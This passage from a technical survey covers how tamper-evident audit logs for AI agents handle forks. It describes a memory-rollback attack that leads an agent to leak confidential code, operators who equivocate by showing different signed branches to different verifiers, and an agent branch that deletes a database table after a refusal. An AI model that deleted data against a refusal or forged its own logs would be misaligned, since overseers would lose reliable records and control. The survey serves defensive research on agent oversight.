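To test this, the researchers restored an old version of an agent's memory, which still listed a code-review service as approved, although the owner had since barred it from seeing confidential code. They tested five other defences in ten trials each, and with every one the agent leaked confidential code in at least seven trials. One defence signs every memory entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures. Another compares tool descriptions with stored hashes, but the attacker had restored the old hashes too. ElephantAgent stopped the attack in all ten trials because its ledger was on other machines.

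The design protects a trusted user from a dishonest host. A dishonest user, who might be the operator, could approve a second ledger and run another copy of the agent on it. Verifiers would therefore have to agree on the ledger's label. A single history also doesn't guarantee that each action happened only once. If the system crashes after an agent makes a payment but before the ledger accepts the new entry, the agent may pay again when someone resubmits the request.

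### When some of the hardware is compromised

Attackers have extracted secrets from all the major kinds of TEE, and a single flaw can affect every machine with the same hardware. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that limits the damage. Several machines keep copies, and one of them, the leader, proposes new batches of records for the others to vote on.

A record can be confirmed at two levels. It is "committed" once a majority of machines has voted for it, which prevents a fork only if the hardware is sound. It is "audited" once larger groups have signed votes for it in two rounds, or every machine has signed one in a single round. An audited record is safe even if an attacker controls some of the machines, up to a limit set in advance.

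Suppose there are five machines, of which one may be compromised and one may fail to respond. Committing a record takes three votes. Auditing it takes four signatures in each of two rounds, or all five in one round. Auditing requires no extra messages because a vote for a later batch also counts for earlier ones. This works because each batch contains the hash of the previous batch.

A compromised leader can send different batches to different machines, and both branches may become committed. The other machines then replace the leader. The new leader collects their branches and chooses one by applying four rules in order:

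1. Keep the branches whose latest certificate from an audit vote comes from the most recent leader's term.
2. If enough machines report a branch that every machine could already have signed it, choose that branch.
3. Otherwise, prefer the branch with records from the most recent term.
4. If there is still a choice, prefer the branch with the highest record number.

The first two rules protect audited records even if some hardware is compromised. The last two protect records that are only committed, and work reliably only if the hardware is sound. Chen and Micali's rules for Algorand compare branch length first, while Pirateship compares it last, after the signed votes have ruled out branches that could displace an audited record. The new leader must also collect enough signatures on its chosen branch before adding to it.

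In one test, a compromised leader sent conflicting batches to two groups of machines. Both groups kept committing records for about two seconds, but auditing stopped almost at once. After a four-second timeout, the machines chose a new leader, and those on the losing branch removed their conflicting records. The log returned to normal about ten seconds after the attack began.

These guarantees depend on the operator correctly judging which machines could fail together. A flaw in a shared software library could compromise more machines than the design allows.

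Mishra and colleagues also built a banking application that makes small transfers once they are committed but holds large ones until they are audited. An agent could likewise read files after a commit but wait for an audit before deleting a table.

### A register that accepts only extensions

A public register can run compare-and-swap on a head that the operator cannot change. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, a contract on a blockchain stores the latest entry from each recorder. The contract accepts a new entry only if it names the stored one as its predecessor. This prevents the recorder from registering a conflicting branch under the same identity, whereas the Flight Recorder's anchors let verifiers detect one.

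In a test, the contract accepted three entries that a recorder had queued while disconnected, and refused an entry submitted out of order. The strict order can cause delays. Waiting for each of 30 entries to be confirmed before sending the next added almost eight minutes. A stuck entry also delays everything queued behind it.

The main weakness is the equivocation window, the time between the recorder signing a record and the register accepting it. During this window, the recorder can sign both r4a and r4b, show them to different verifiers, and decide later which to register. A test confirmed that the register then contains no evidence of the unregistered branch.

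The window lasts as long as the recorder stays offline, and the design doesn't limit how long that can be. A recorder can also discard a record it dislikes before registering it. A verifier that waits for registration avoids relying on a branch that never reaches the register, but it learns about the agent's actions later. The paper suggests having witnesses sign the recorder's heads and share them with each other. This could expose the hidden branch if at least one honest witness had received it.

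### What the mechanisms cost

The published measurements come from very different tests, so they show the rough size of each cost rather than which mechanism is fastest.

| Mechanism | Source | Measured cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-swap | He and Yu | 32 µs per change | a Python model with no real database |
| Single writer | Zhang | under 1.3 ms per action (median) | the full PunkGo system |
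| Witness signatures | Qin and colleagues | 4.1, 30.1 and 110.4 ms per record (medians) | 10, 50 and 100 robots simulated as programs on one computer |
| Ledger in trusted hardware | Jin and colleagues | 2–7% more time per task | coding tasks, with all machines in one data centre |
| Log that tolerates compromised hardware | Mishra and colleagues | 345,000 transactions per second, against 520,000 for a simpler signed log | seven machines, against five for the simpler log |
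| Register that accepts only extensions | *Threshold Choice* | 10.9–17.8 seconds and 216,998 units of gas per entry | an Ethereum test network |

Most of these delays are small for an agent that spends several seconds waiting for a model's reply. In the ElephantAgent tests, the model took 7 to 51 seconds per task, and the protection added 0.6 to 1 second.

The register is much slower, and each entry uses more than twice as much gas as a Flight Recorder anchor. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, an entry would cost about $16 on Ethereum or half a cent on a layer-2 network. An operator would therefore usually register records in batches, which lengthens the equivocation window.

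### Finality and checkpoints

Finality limits how much of the history a fork-choice rule can change. Verifiers agree on a checkpoint, which is a head they will never replace, and apply the rule only to records after it. If *K* is the checkpoint, *S* the set of valid branches and *F* the fork-choice rule, the canonical branch is

*F*({*b* in *S* : *b* contains *K*}).

In practice, a verifier does the following:

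1. Discard every branch that does not contain the last checkpoint, however highly it ranks.
2. Apply the fork-choice rule to the remaining branches.
3. When a later head on the chosen branch has enough witness signatures, make it the new checkpoint.

Suppose four of the five witnesses have signed *H*(r5a), the head of branch A. If the operator then releases branch B, verifiers discard it, even though it is longer and has the smaller hash. This stops the late-release attack on any history that verifiers have already made final. If the last checkpoint is instead still *H*(r3), both branches contain it, and verifiers have to use the rule to choose between them.

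Verifiers need a way to choose checkpoints that never leaves them with conflicting ones. If each verifier made every record final after an hour, they could disagree permanently, as under the first-seen rule. Witness signatures prevent this if the threshold is high enough. In Pirateship, audited records can serve as checkpoints, but committed records cannot, because the machines may still remove them.

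The drawback is that a false record can become final too, and verifiers can then only add a correction after it.

Checkpoints also affect how an honest operator recovers from a failure. Suppose the witnesses have signed the head at record 5,000, but the operator's backup ends at record 4,800. The witnesses will refuse a new record 4,801, but the recorder needs only the hash of record 5,000 to write record 5,001, and the witnesses have that hash. The log can continue with a gap of 200 records. If someone finds the missing records, verifiers can check them against the signed head.

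### Stopping or continuing in a network partition

A network partition is a failure that leaves some machines unable to reach others. A recorder that cannot reach the machine that stores the current head must either stop or write records that may later conflict with another recorder's.

Suppose two copies of a recorder are on opposite sides of a partition and both have *H*(r3) as their latest head. Neither can detect whether the other is still running. If both keep writing, they create a fork. To prevent this, each copy must stop writing unless it can confirm that the other cannot write.

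ElephantAgent stops if it cannot reach its ledger. This prevents the agent from acting on an outdated state, but anyone who can block the connection can halt the agent. The recorder in *Threshold Choice* instead keeps running and queues its records. If the recorder is honest and no other copy is running, the queue joins the register without conflict.

If a log requires signatures from four of its five witnesses, one side of a split can continue only if it has at least four of them. If the split is three to two, both sides have to stop. Lowering the threshold to three would let the larger side continue, but a single dishonest witness could then create a fork by signing for both sides.

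A trusted counter attached to the recorder avoids part of this problem because it works without a network. Only the copy with access to the device can continue the log, and the device cannot sign two records with the same counter value. The counter therefore prevents equivocation during a network outage, although the operator can still hide the latest records.

Mishra and colleagues let operators choose separately how many failures a log should survive without forking and how many without stopping. The number of machines needed is

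*N* ≥ 2(*c* + *f*live) + *f*safe + 1

where *c* is the number of machines that may crash, *f*live is the number of compromised machines the log must survive without stopping, and *f*safe is the number it must survive without forking. If one machine may be compromised and none crash, two machines are enough to prevent a fork, but the log needs four if it must also keep running.

An agent can choose differently for different actions. While disconnected, it could keep reading files and mark the resulting records as provisional, but hold back payments, emails and deletions until the log has accepted a record of each request. If verifiers later reject the provisional records, the agent can repeat the reads, and no payment, email or deletion depends on a discarded branch.

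## What becomes of the branches not chosen

When the users of a cryptocurrency abandon a branch, the payments on it become void. A payment is only an entry in the ledger, so the buyer has the coins again. An agent's log, however, describes events outside the log. If the agent really deleted the table, the table stays deleted even if verifiers choose branch A, in which the agent accepted a refusal.

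Choosing a canonical branch can settle which state the agent continues from. On branch A, the agent resumes with a refused request in its history and writes its next record at position 6. On branch B, it resumes at position 7 with no refusal in its history. The operator and the verifiers can settle these details by agreement, but agreement can't restore a deleted table. An agent that resumes from A should therefore query the database before relying on its own history, and add a record if the table is missing.

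A record on either branch may also describe something that never happened, even if the recorder is honest. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a system in which the component that carries out actions must get a sealed record from the recorder before it makes any lasting change. This prevents unlogged deletions, as long as no other component has the credentials to delete anything. But if the machine crashes after the record is sealed and before the deletion, the log records a deletion that didn't take place. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, likewise separate the authorization of a tool request from its completion by the remote service.

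Verifiers still have to decide what to do about the other branch. They can keep it as evidence, suspend both branches, exclude whoever signed them, or merge the two.

### Keeping the other branch as evidence

The recorder can link to the other branch from the chosen one. If the verifiers choose A, its next record, r6a, can contain the fork point, the head *H*(r6b) and the address of a stored copy of branch B. Every later record on A then also commits to B. If someone with the key later adds records to B, the link does not cover them, and a verifier can tell them apart from the records originally found.

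Keeping the branch takes little storage, about 5 megabytes for 10,000 records at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. It preserves the conflicting signatures as proof of equivocation, along with r4b, which may be the only record of the command that deleted the table. Investigators will need r4b if the database server's log later confirms the deletion.

The weakness is that the recorder, which may be under suspicion, has to write the link. Verifiers should keep their own copies, and witnesses could decline to sign any new head on A until the link appears. Software that displays the log also has to follow the link, or most readers will see only the refusal.

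### Suspending both branches

*Chain of Consciousness* suspends both branches. Alex and colleagues argue that this gives a legitimate operator a reason to settle the conflict quickly and keeps a hostile copy from gaining any advantage in the meantime. Suspension makes most sense when acting on the wrong branch could do serious damage, for example when the branches disagree about whether a person raised the agent's payment limit.

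If verifiers suspend a log whenever two of its records conflict, anyone who steals the signing key can halt an honest agent. The thief signs a record that conflicts with the latest one and sends both to a verifier. Even after the recorder replaces the key, the thief can use the old one to fork earlier parts of the log. Verifiers could limit the damage by suspending a log only for conflicts after its last checkpoint. They would keep earlier conflicts as evidence without stopping the agent.

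If the operator may have written both branches, an auditor or another agreed party has to resolve the conflict instead.

An agent can keep working after its log is suspended, but then nobody has an accepted record of what it does during the dispute. The harness therefore has to block the agent's tools too, or start a new log whose first record contains the heads of both branches.

### Excluding the signer

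*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol through which agents with different owners find one another and exchange information and skills. Each agent keeps a ledger of signed blocks from many authors. Every block has a sequence number from its author and lists as parents all the heads its author knows of. If two agents write at the same time, they create two heads, and the next block joins them, so an ordinary fork of this kind needs no remedy.

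If an author signs two different blocks with the same sequence number, the other agents blacklist that author without having to work out which block is true. They reject its later blocks, stop choosing it as a partner and refuse its requests for information.

This treats a restored backup or a stolen key as harshly as fraud. A dishonest operator may even lose less than an honest one, because anyone can join the network. The dishonest operator can return with a new key, though without the trust the old identity had earned.

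Exclusion can also affect honest agents if they learn of a conflict at different times. Suppose agent X has blacklisted M, but agent Y has not yet heard of the conflict. Y accepts M's next block and names it as a parent of Y's own next block. X rejects M's block, so when Y's block arrives, X is missing one of its parents. The protocol then prevents X from accepting Y's honest block unless a finalized checkpoint already covers the missing parent.

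The evidence must also survive the ledger's routine clean-up. Agents can delete old blocks after a checkpoint to save space, and an agent that restarts rebuilds its blacklist from what it has stored. If it has deleted one of the two conflicting blocks and has no other record of the conflict, it could readmit their author.

### Merging the branches

A merge record has two predecessors instead of one. To join A and B, the recorder would write a record at position 7 with the digest

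*h*₇ = *H*(encode(*event*₇, 7, *H*(r5a), *H*(r6b))).

A verifier checks the links back along both branches to r3. The log is now a directed acyclic graph, a set of records whose links can branch and rejoin but never form a loop.

To read the graph as a single list, verifiers use a topological sort, which always puts a record after its predecessors. The links don't determine the order of r4a and r4b, so the sort needs a tie-break. Rhodes and Kang compare the sequence number that the recorder gave each event, and then the event's identifier. With positions as the sequence numbers and hashes as the identifiers, the example works out as follows:

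1. List r0 to r3, whose order the links fix.
2. Compare r4a with r4b. Both are at position 4, and r4b has the smaller hash, so r4b comes first.
3. List r4a next, because its position is lower than r5b's.
4. Compare r5a with r5b by hash and list them in that order.
5. List r6b, and then the merge record.

Every verifier gets the same list, but its entries show the agent deleting the table, then asking for approval to delete it, and then receiving a refusal. r4b comes before r4a only because the entries were sorted by hash, so their order is not evidence of which event came first.

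Rhodes and Kang designed their sort for parallel events in one log, where a single trusted recorder assigns the sequence numbers. They also require a definite order between any two events that change the same resource. If r5a had added rows to the table, a merge with branch B would break this requirement, because neither r5a nor r4b leads to the other.

Merging works best when both branches are accurate. After a restored backup, it preserves the 200 lost records alongside the new ones, and after two processes collide, it keeps the records of both. When the branches contradict each other, the merged log contains the contradiction, and a thief's forged records have the same standing as the genuine ones.

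### How Matrix merges conflicting histories

Combining two lists of events is easier than deciding which permissions and settings apply afterwards. Matrix, an open chat protocol, has to do both. Each chat room is copied across many servers, and *State Resolution v2 for the Hopelessly Unmathematical* explains that every server has to work out the room's state independently. The state includes who the members are and who may join.

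Events in a room form a graph much like the one above. According to *Room Version 2*, a specification of the room's rules, an ordinary message leaves the state unchanged, while a state event replaces one entry. When an event has several predecessors, the server combines the states that follow each of them. In outline, it does this in three steps:

1. Separate the entries on which all the branches agree from those on which they conflict.
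2. Sort the events behind the conflicts. The sender's authority matters more than the time given in the event, because a dishonest server can choose its own timestamps.
3. Go through the sorted events and apply each one only if the rules allow it, given the state built up so far.

In the older algorithm, the server began step 3 with the agreed entries already in place, so it could judge an old event by newer facts. For example, an administrator might set the rule for joining a room and later leave. If all the branches agree that the administrator has left, the server starts with that departure in place and may reject the earlier rule because its sender is no longer a member.

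Matrix developers call the result a state reset, which Matrix Conference's *Improving the security of the federation protocol* (2025) defines as an unintended rollback of room state. *Yet another case of state reset in State Resolution v2*, a user's bug report on GitHub, describes a room whose joining rule had reset, although the last state event was about two hours old. Fifty-one membership entries had also reset, and the user suspected that losing the rule had caused this.

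*Project Hydra* (Dougal, 2025) describes the redesign that followed. The developers worked on it in secret because it concerned security flaws, and on 13 June 2025 they shared it with the maintainers of all known server programs that used the algorithm. The maintainers released their updates together on 11 August. The first change listed in *State Res v2.1*, the developers' guide to the new algorithm, is that the server begins step 3 with an empty state. In the example, the server then checks the older rule without the administrator's departure already in place.

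The new algorithm is part of room version 12, and existing rooms do not switch to it automatically. *Room Administration* explains that an upgrade creates a new room with a link to the old one. In its *Weekly Recap* (2025), the hosting company etke.cc told customers that only public rooms were considered at risk and that only version 12 rooms had the fixes.

An agent log that permits merging needs the same kind of version number. If verifiers ran different versions of the merge algorithm, they could compute different permissions from identical records. The log's first record could specify the version.

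Matrix can settle a room's membership by merging because the member list is whatever the servers compute. A merged agent log could settle the agent's tool permissions in the same way, but not whether the database table exists, because that does not depend on what the verifiers compute.

### Promoting one of several deliberate forks

Developers who fork a log on purpose can avoid most of these problems by keeping each branch private until they choose one. *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared log for data streams, such as sensor readings or stock levels, that both ordinary programs and agents use. An agent works on a fork that keeps receiving new records from the parent log, but programs that read the parent don't see what the agent writes.

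Suppose several agents, each with a different model, are moderating the same stream of images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each agent creates a promotable fork and writes its decisions there.
2. A person or program tests each fork, for example by running a copy of the software that will use the decisions.
3. Someone promotes the best fork, which takes the parent's place.
4. The system squashes the other promotable forks, meaning that it deletes them.

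Only the first promotion succeeds, so two forks can't both replace the parent. Until someone promotes or squashes the forks, programs can't read the parent's records past the fork point, because a promotion would insert the agent's records among them. Programs can still add records to the parent, but the system can't yet return those records' positions. Bhat and colleagues suggest keeping this period short by doing the slow analysis on an ordinary fork and creating the promotable one only when the agent's records are ready.

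An unpromoted fork has no outside effect as long as the agent has only written to the log. If the agent also sent an email, squashing the fork deletes the record of the email, but the email has still been sent. An audit log should therefore keep the forks that its operator rejects. Agents exploring alternatives should not have access to tools with outside effects until someone has promoted their fork.

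### Checking a fork against what the agent has already done

Some agents have to act before they know which branch they will keep. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L and merges that branch into its current work. If the software has access only to the restored files, it may ask for the same approval again or pay L as well.

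Their proposed runtime, the program that controls the agent's tool calls, keeps a record that the agent can't change. Restoring a checkpoint does not erase earlier authorizations from it. The record also shows which calls refer to the same action, so a repeated request for approval reuses the approval the school already gave. The text of a call isn't enough to identify the action, because "approve purchase 42" could be a repeat of an old call or a new request.

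Before it allows a fork, restore or merge, the runtime does the following:

1. It lists every way the task could finish within the policy, given what the agent has already done.
2. It removes any sequence of calls that could make a still-required result impossible.
3. If nothing is left, it rejects the change and returns a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise, it allows only the remaining sequences.

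Two plans that are each safe can still fail this check together. Suppose a company needs two ways to release software. In a normal release, approval comes before deployment. In an emergency, the agent deploys first and files a report afterwards. The policy forbids approval after deployment, so once the agent deploys without approval, the normal release can no longer finish. If the runtime prevents this, the emergency release is impossible. The runtime therefore rejects a workflow that must keep both options open.

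The check can also reject a change that only removes options. If the school still requires the option of buying from R, the agent can't drop that branch until the school permits it or the purchase from R is complete, even if everything left on L obeys the policy.

Zheng and colleagues checked the core of the method with the proof assistant Lean and tested every form of fork, restore and merge they define. Their guarantee assumes that every tool call goes through the runtime. It applies to future authorizations, so the check can't undo either payment if the agent has already paid both suppliers outside the runtime.

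### Permissions and budgets on two live branches

Two copies of an agent can overspend together even if neither breaks its own limit. If an agent that may spend 100 units forks and each copy keeps that permission, the two can spend 200 in total. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by keeping the budget in a ledger outside the agents and dividing the remaining budget between the copies when an agent forks.

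Let *G* be the original budget, *c* the total that all versions of the agent have spent so far, and *b*ᵢ what active agent *i* may still spend. The ledger requires

*c* + Σ *b*ᵢ ≤ *G*.

If the agent has spent 30 units before the fork, its two successors might receive 40 and 30. The ledger withdraws the parent's authority and activates both successors in a single transaction, so a crash can't leave all three able to spend. An exclusive permission, such as the right to delete a table, can go to at most one successor.

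Restoring an old version doesn't restore its budget. If the successor with 40 units spends 10 and the operator then replaces it with an earlier version, the replacement gets at most 30. It also gets a new identity, even if its files are identical, so it can't use the earlier version's authorizations.

Dividing budgets doesn't prevent successors from combining their permissions in dangerous ways. One successor may have permission to read confidential data and the other to send messages outside the company. Together they could send out the data, although nobody authorized that. Zhu and Wang therefore require the complete action, including the data and its destination, to pass a check under one agent's current authority or a newly issued grant. Their system has no operation that merges two agents and adds their permissions.

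When someone revokes an ancestor's authority, all the descendants that depend on it lose theirs too. A descendant that was offline at the time fails its next check with the ledger, even if it still has a copy of its old permission.

An external ledger would also limit the damage from an undeclared copy. If both copies of the database agent use the same identity, the ledger charges their spending to the same balance, and together they can't spend more than remains. Their logs may still fork. When verifiers choose one branch, the ledger still has to count what the agent spent on the other branch.

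The guarantee holds only if every payment and other protected action goes through the ledger's checks. Zhu and Wang's prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 prepared cases through each of two interfaces, but it does not verify digital signatures. A real deployment would have to verify them, or an impostor could request a fork or spend the budget.

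## What published agent-log specifications say about forks

Several authors have begun writing specifications for agent logs, so that an auditor could check logs from different companies with the same software. Six of these, all from 2026, differ in how they link records and in whether they mention forks. None has a rule for choosing between two valid branches.

### The status of an Internet-Draft

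All six are Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months, its author can replace it at any time, and it carries a notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress".

These are also individual drafts, meaning no IETF working group has adopted them. Sharif labelled the March version of *Agent Audit Trail* "Standards Track", but the IETF's public tracker listed no intended status for it. In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2025) noted that the IETF had no standard for verifiable records of agent conversations.

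The six drafts are:

- *Agent Audit Trail*, by Sharif, which specifies log records in JSON. The second version is dated 19 August 2026.
- *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), which packs the log of one agent session into an archive with a program for checking it. The second version is from September.
- *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), from August, which specifies signed records that a verifier can check without a network connection.
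- *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), from July, which specifies signed records and three possible verdicts on them.
- *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), from February, which specifies one record for a whole conversation. This version expired on 29 August.
- *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), from May, which describes who should record what but does not fix a format. It expires on 19 November.

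There are others. Sahu lists seven related formats, including Emirdag's.

### How the drafts compare

| Draft | What the hash covers, and the encoding | Signatures | Head stored outside the operator's control | Forks | What a verifier must do about a fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | the whole previous record, in RFC 8785 form | optional | recommended | forbidden within a session | flag a broken chain as tampered; no instructions for two separate copies |
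| Stone | seven fields of each record, as JSON with sorted names and no white space | optional | not required | no mention | no instructions |
| Sahu | the exact bytes of the previous line | required on every record | only if the operator needs to detect truncation | a warning about concurrent writers | report a broken link; no instructions for two separate copies |
| Msebenzi | the previous record without its signature, in RFC 8785 form | required on every record | not required | acknowledged as a limitation | no instructions |
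| Birkholz and colleagues | no chain; a signature can cover the bytes of the whole conversation record | recommended | optional | no mention | no instructions |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | no fixed format | expected from an auditing service | expected for important records, but optional overall | no mention of forks in an agent's log | no instructions |

Sharif gives the clearest rule. Two records in a session may not have the same parent, and if an agent splits into parallel paths, each path needs its own session. The parent session's log records the new session's identifier. This avoids the circular reference in *Chain of Consciousness*, because the parent session refers to the child by identifier rather than by hash. But an identifier does not commit to any contents, so an operator could write two different child sessions under the same identifier.

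The rule also conflicts with how an operator might recover from a crash. Sharif requires the recorder to add an error record when the agent resumes. If the recorder restarts from a backup that ends at record 4,800, this error record has the same parent as the lost record 4,801. An honest operator following the recovery instructions would then have forked the session.

Sahu tells each signer to keep a separate log, because concurrent writers produce forks. This advice doesn't help if someone copies an agent together with its key, since both copies are then the same signer. The format of Birkholz and colleagues allows conversations to branch like a tree, so two messages can share a parent without error.

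### The two branches under two verification procedures

Suppose the database agent's recorder signs every record, and branches A and B have the same session identifier.

Under Sharif's procedure, a verifier does the following:

1. Check that r0 has no predecessor.
2. Hash each record and compare the result with the digest in the next record.
3. Check any signatures.
4. Check that the times never go backwards and that each record names its parent.
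5. Check that the recorder wrote any refusal before the action could run, and that no random value appears twice.

Msebenzi's procedure stops at the first failure:

1. Parse the file strictly and find the signer's public key.
2. Check that the key matches the fingerprint inside the record.
3. Check the record's position and its link to the previous record.
4. Recompute a hash that identifies the requested action, and compare it with the one in the record.
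5. Check the signature and the time, and the closing checkpoint if there is one.

A record that passes every step is VALID. It is INVALID if the verifier found a key but the record failed a check against it, or if the record names an unsafe place to fetch the key. It is UNVERIFIABLE if the verifier could not determine whether it is valid.

| What the verifier receives | Result under Sharif | Result under Msebenzi |
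|---|---|---|
| Branch A alone | passes | VALID |
| Branch B alone | passes | VALID |
| A and B as separate files | both pass | both VALID |
| One file with r4b directly after r4a | broken chain at r4b, flagged as tampered | UNVERIFIABLE, because r4b has the number 4 but is in position 5 |

Neither procedure compares separate files, even when both have the same session identifier. Msebenzi acknowledges that the format does not protect against equivocation.

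Both results for the combined file are misleading. Sharif's verifier reports tampering even when two honest processes collided and nobody altered a record. In a high-risk system, the break must also trigger an alert within an hour, but the alert goes to the operator, who may have caused the fork.

Msebenzi's verifier gives the same verdict as when it cannot download the key. Yet the file contains two valid signatures for the same position, which is strong evidence that someone with the key signed conflicting records. Msebenzi lets software report a more detailed result alongside the verdict, so a developer could add one for conflicting records. Without any change to the format, a verifier could also index the records it has seen by session identifier and position, and compare each new record with any earlier one for the same session and position.

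Sharif also requires the recorder in a high-risk system to log the authorization for any change to outside data before the change happens. Branch B contains no such record before the deletion. It would still pass, because the verification steps check the timing of refusals and requests for human review but don't check this rule.

### What two conflicting records prove in each format

If an auditor has only r4a and r4b, their signatures prove a conflict under Sharif, Sahu and Msebenzi, because both records name r3 as their predecessor. If the auditor has only r5a and r5b, those two records are enough under Msebenzi, because its signatures cover the session and the position. Under Sharif and Sahu, the auditor also needs the records before them, because r5a and r5b have different predecessors and no position numbers.

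Sahu's format also has a gap at the start of the log. The first record has no previous digest, and no record contains an identifier for the log. Two different first records signed with the same key could therefore belong to two legitimate logs.

In Stone's format, the recorder signs one hash for the whole session instead of signing each record. Two different signed hashes for the same session do not prove a conflict, because the recorder may have exported the session twice, once halfway through and once at the end. The auditor needs the full list of record hashes from both exports to determine whether they conflict.

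### When comparing heads gives the wrong answer

In Stone's format, two copies of a log can have the same head but different histories, so verifiers can't confirm that copies match by comparing heads. The hash of a record covers its number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous digest, but not the tool's inputs and outputs. Stone left these out so that the recorder could shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain.

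Suppose r4b calls a general database tool with a command to delete the table. Anyone with the file can replace that command with one that counts the rows. Every hash and the signature remain valid, so an operator could send the insurer a log showing the deletion and the regulator a log showing the row count, both under the same signed head. Neither comparing heads nor checking an anchor would expose this.

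Stone also states that the log proves exactly which JavaScript code an agent ran, because it stores the code and a hash of it. Both are in the input field, so someone who changes the code can change its hash too. The archive includes its own checking program, whose sample output ends with "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified." A dishonest operator could supply a program that always prints this, so a verifier who doesn't trust the operator should use the separately distributed checker that Stone offers.

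Other formats have the opposite problem, in which two copies of one history have different heads. In Sahu's format, a record may contain extra fields that the signature does not cover, but the digest in the next record covers every byte of the line. An outsider can therefore add a field to the last record of a log without invalidating its signature. This changes the head, so a verifier might wrongly accuse the recorder of equivocation.

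Sharif includes an ECDSA signature in the hash. As in did:plc, an outsider can alter that signature and so change the head, but Sharif lacks did:plc's safeguard against this. Msebenzi avoids both problems by signing every field except the signature and leaving the signature out of the hash. Under the other two formats, a verifier should compare the signed contents of two records before treating different heads as proof of a fork.

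Deletion for privacy can also look like a fork. Under Sharif's rules, the recorder replaces a deleted record with a tombstone, which keeps the identifier and previous digest but removes the contents. An auditor with an older copy of the log has two different records with the same previous digest. Unlike the branches of a real fork, the two copies match again at the next record, which still contains the digest of the original record.

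The tombstone stores that digest so that verifiers can accept the mismatch. But in an unsigned log, anyone who can write to the file could replace r4b with a tombstone that gives a privacy request as the reason. A verifier would see that a record was missing, but not that it recorded the deletion of a table.

### Transparency services and receipts

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, offers a way to keep a record outside the operator's control. The IETF has published its architecture as RFC 9943. It works as follows:

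1. The recorder signs a statement, such as the log's current head or a whole conversation record.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which adds it to the service's own append-only log.
3. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement has a place in that log.
4. The recorder attaches the receipt to the statement, and a verifier checks both.

Birkholz and colleagues include a field for receipts in their signed format. They explain that a signature alone cannot stop a signer from later disowning a record, and that a receipt provides independent evidence of the record's date. Kuehlewind and Birkholz expect an auditing service to register important records. Sahu and Msebenzi make registration optional.

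If the operator registers only *H*(r5a), an insurer who requires a receipt will reject branch B. But the operator could register both heads and get two genuine receipts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe the transparency log as "non-equivocating", but the term applies to the service's log, which can contain two conflicting statements from one recorder without equivocating.

To find the conflict, the insurer has to search the service's log for other statements about the same session. Birkholz and colleagues' format makes this search easier because its signed header includes an issuer and a subject, although an operator could use a different subject for each branch. A service could prevent the conflict by accepting only heads that extend the last one, but none of the six drafts requires this.

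The operator can also equivocate until it registers something. Birkholz and colleagues tell recorders to sign only when a conversation ends or at set checkpoints, while Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow registration to wait for a network connection.

A dishonest transparency service could itself show different logs to different auditors, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend that operators concerned about this register with several services and check that the services agree. To protect privacy, the operator can register a hash instead of the conversation, but the entry still reveals that an interaction took place and when.

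Their architecture could also help settle which branch is true, because each tool or outside service records the requests it receives independently of the agent. The database's record would show whether a deletion command arrived. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if the service refuses to record what happened, or if one operator controls every part of the system. A company whose agent maintains the company's own database may well have that control.

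### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article does not mention hash chains, signatures or forks, so an operator could comply with a log that has none of the protections in these drafts. It applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database table.

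Sharif's August version gives an outdated start date for the logging duty, August 2026. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, the dates Zhao gives.

Sharif makes two other mistakes about the article. Sharif claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognized standards, but that paragraph lists the kinds of events that logs must cover. Sharif's compliance checklist also applies four detailed requirements, such as recording who verified a match, to every high-risk system. Those requirements apply only to biometric identification systems, as Birkholz and colleagues explain.

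Other rules come closer to requiring tamper evidence. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven legal and industry frameworks and concluded that all require some protection against unauthorized changes to logs. They cite four in support: the payment card industry's security standard, the US government's rules for cloud services, an auditing standard for service companies and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They do not cite the AI Act on this point.

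Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. It makes no exception for a branch that verifiers have rejected, so a provider that deletes branch B as soon as everyone has agreed on branch A could be in breach.
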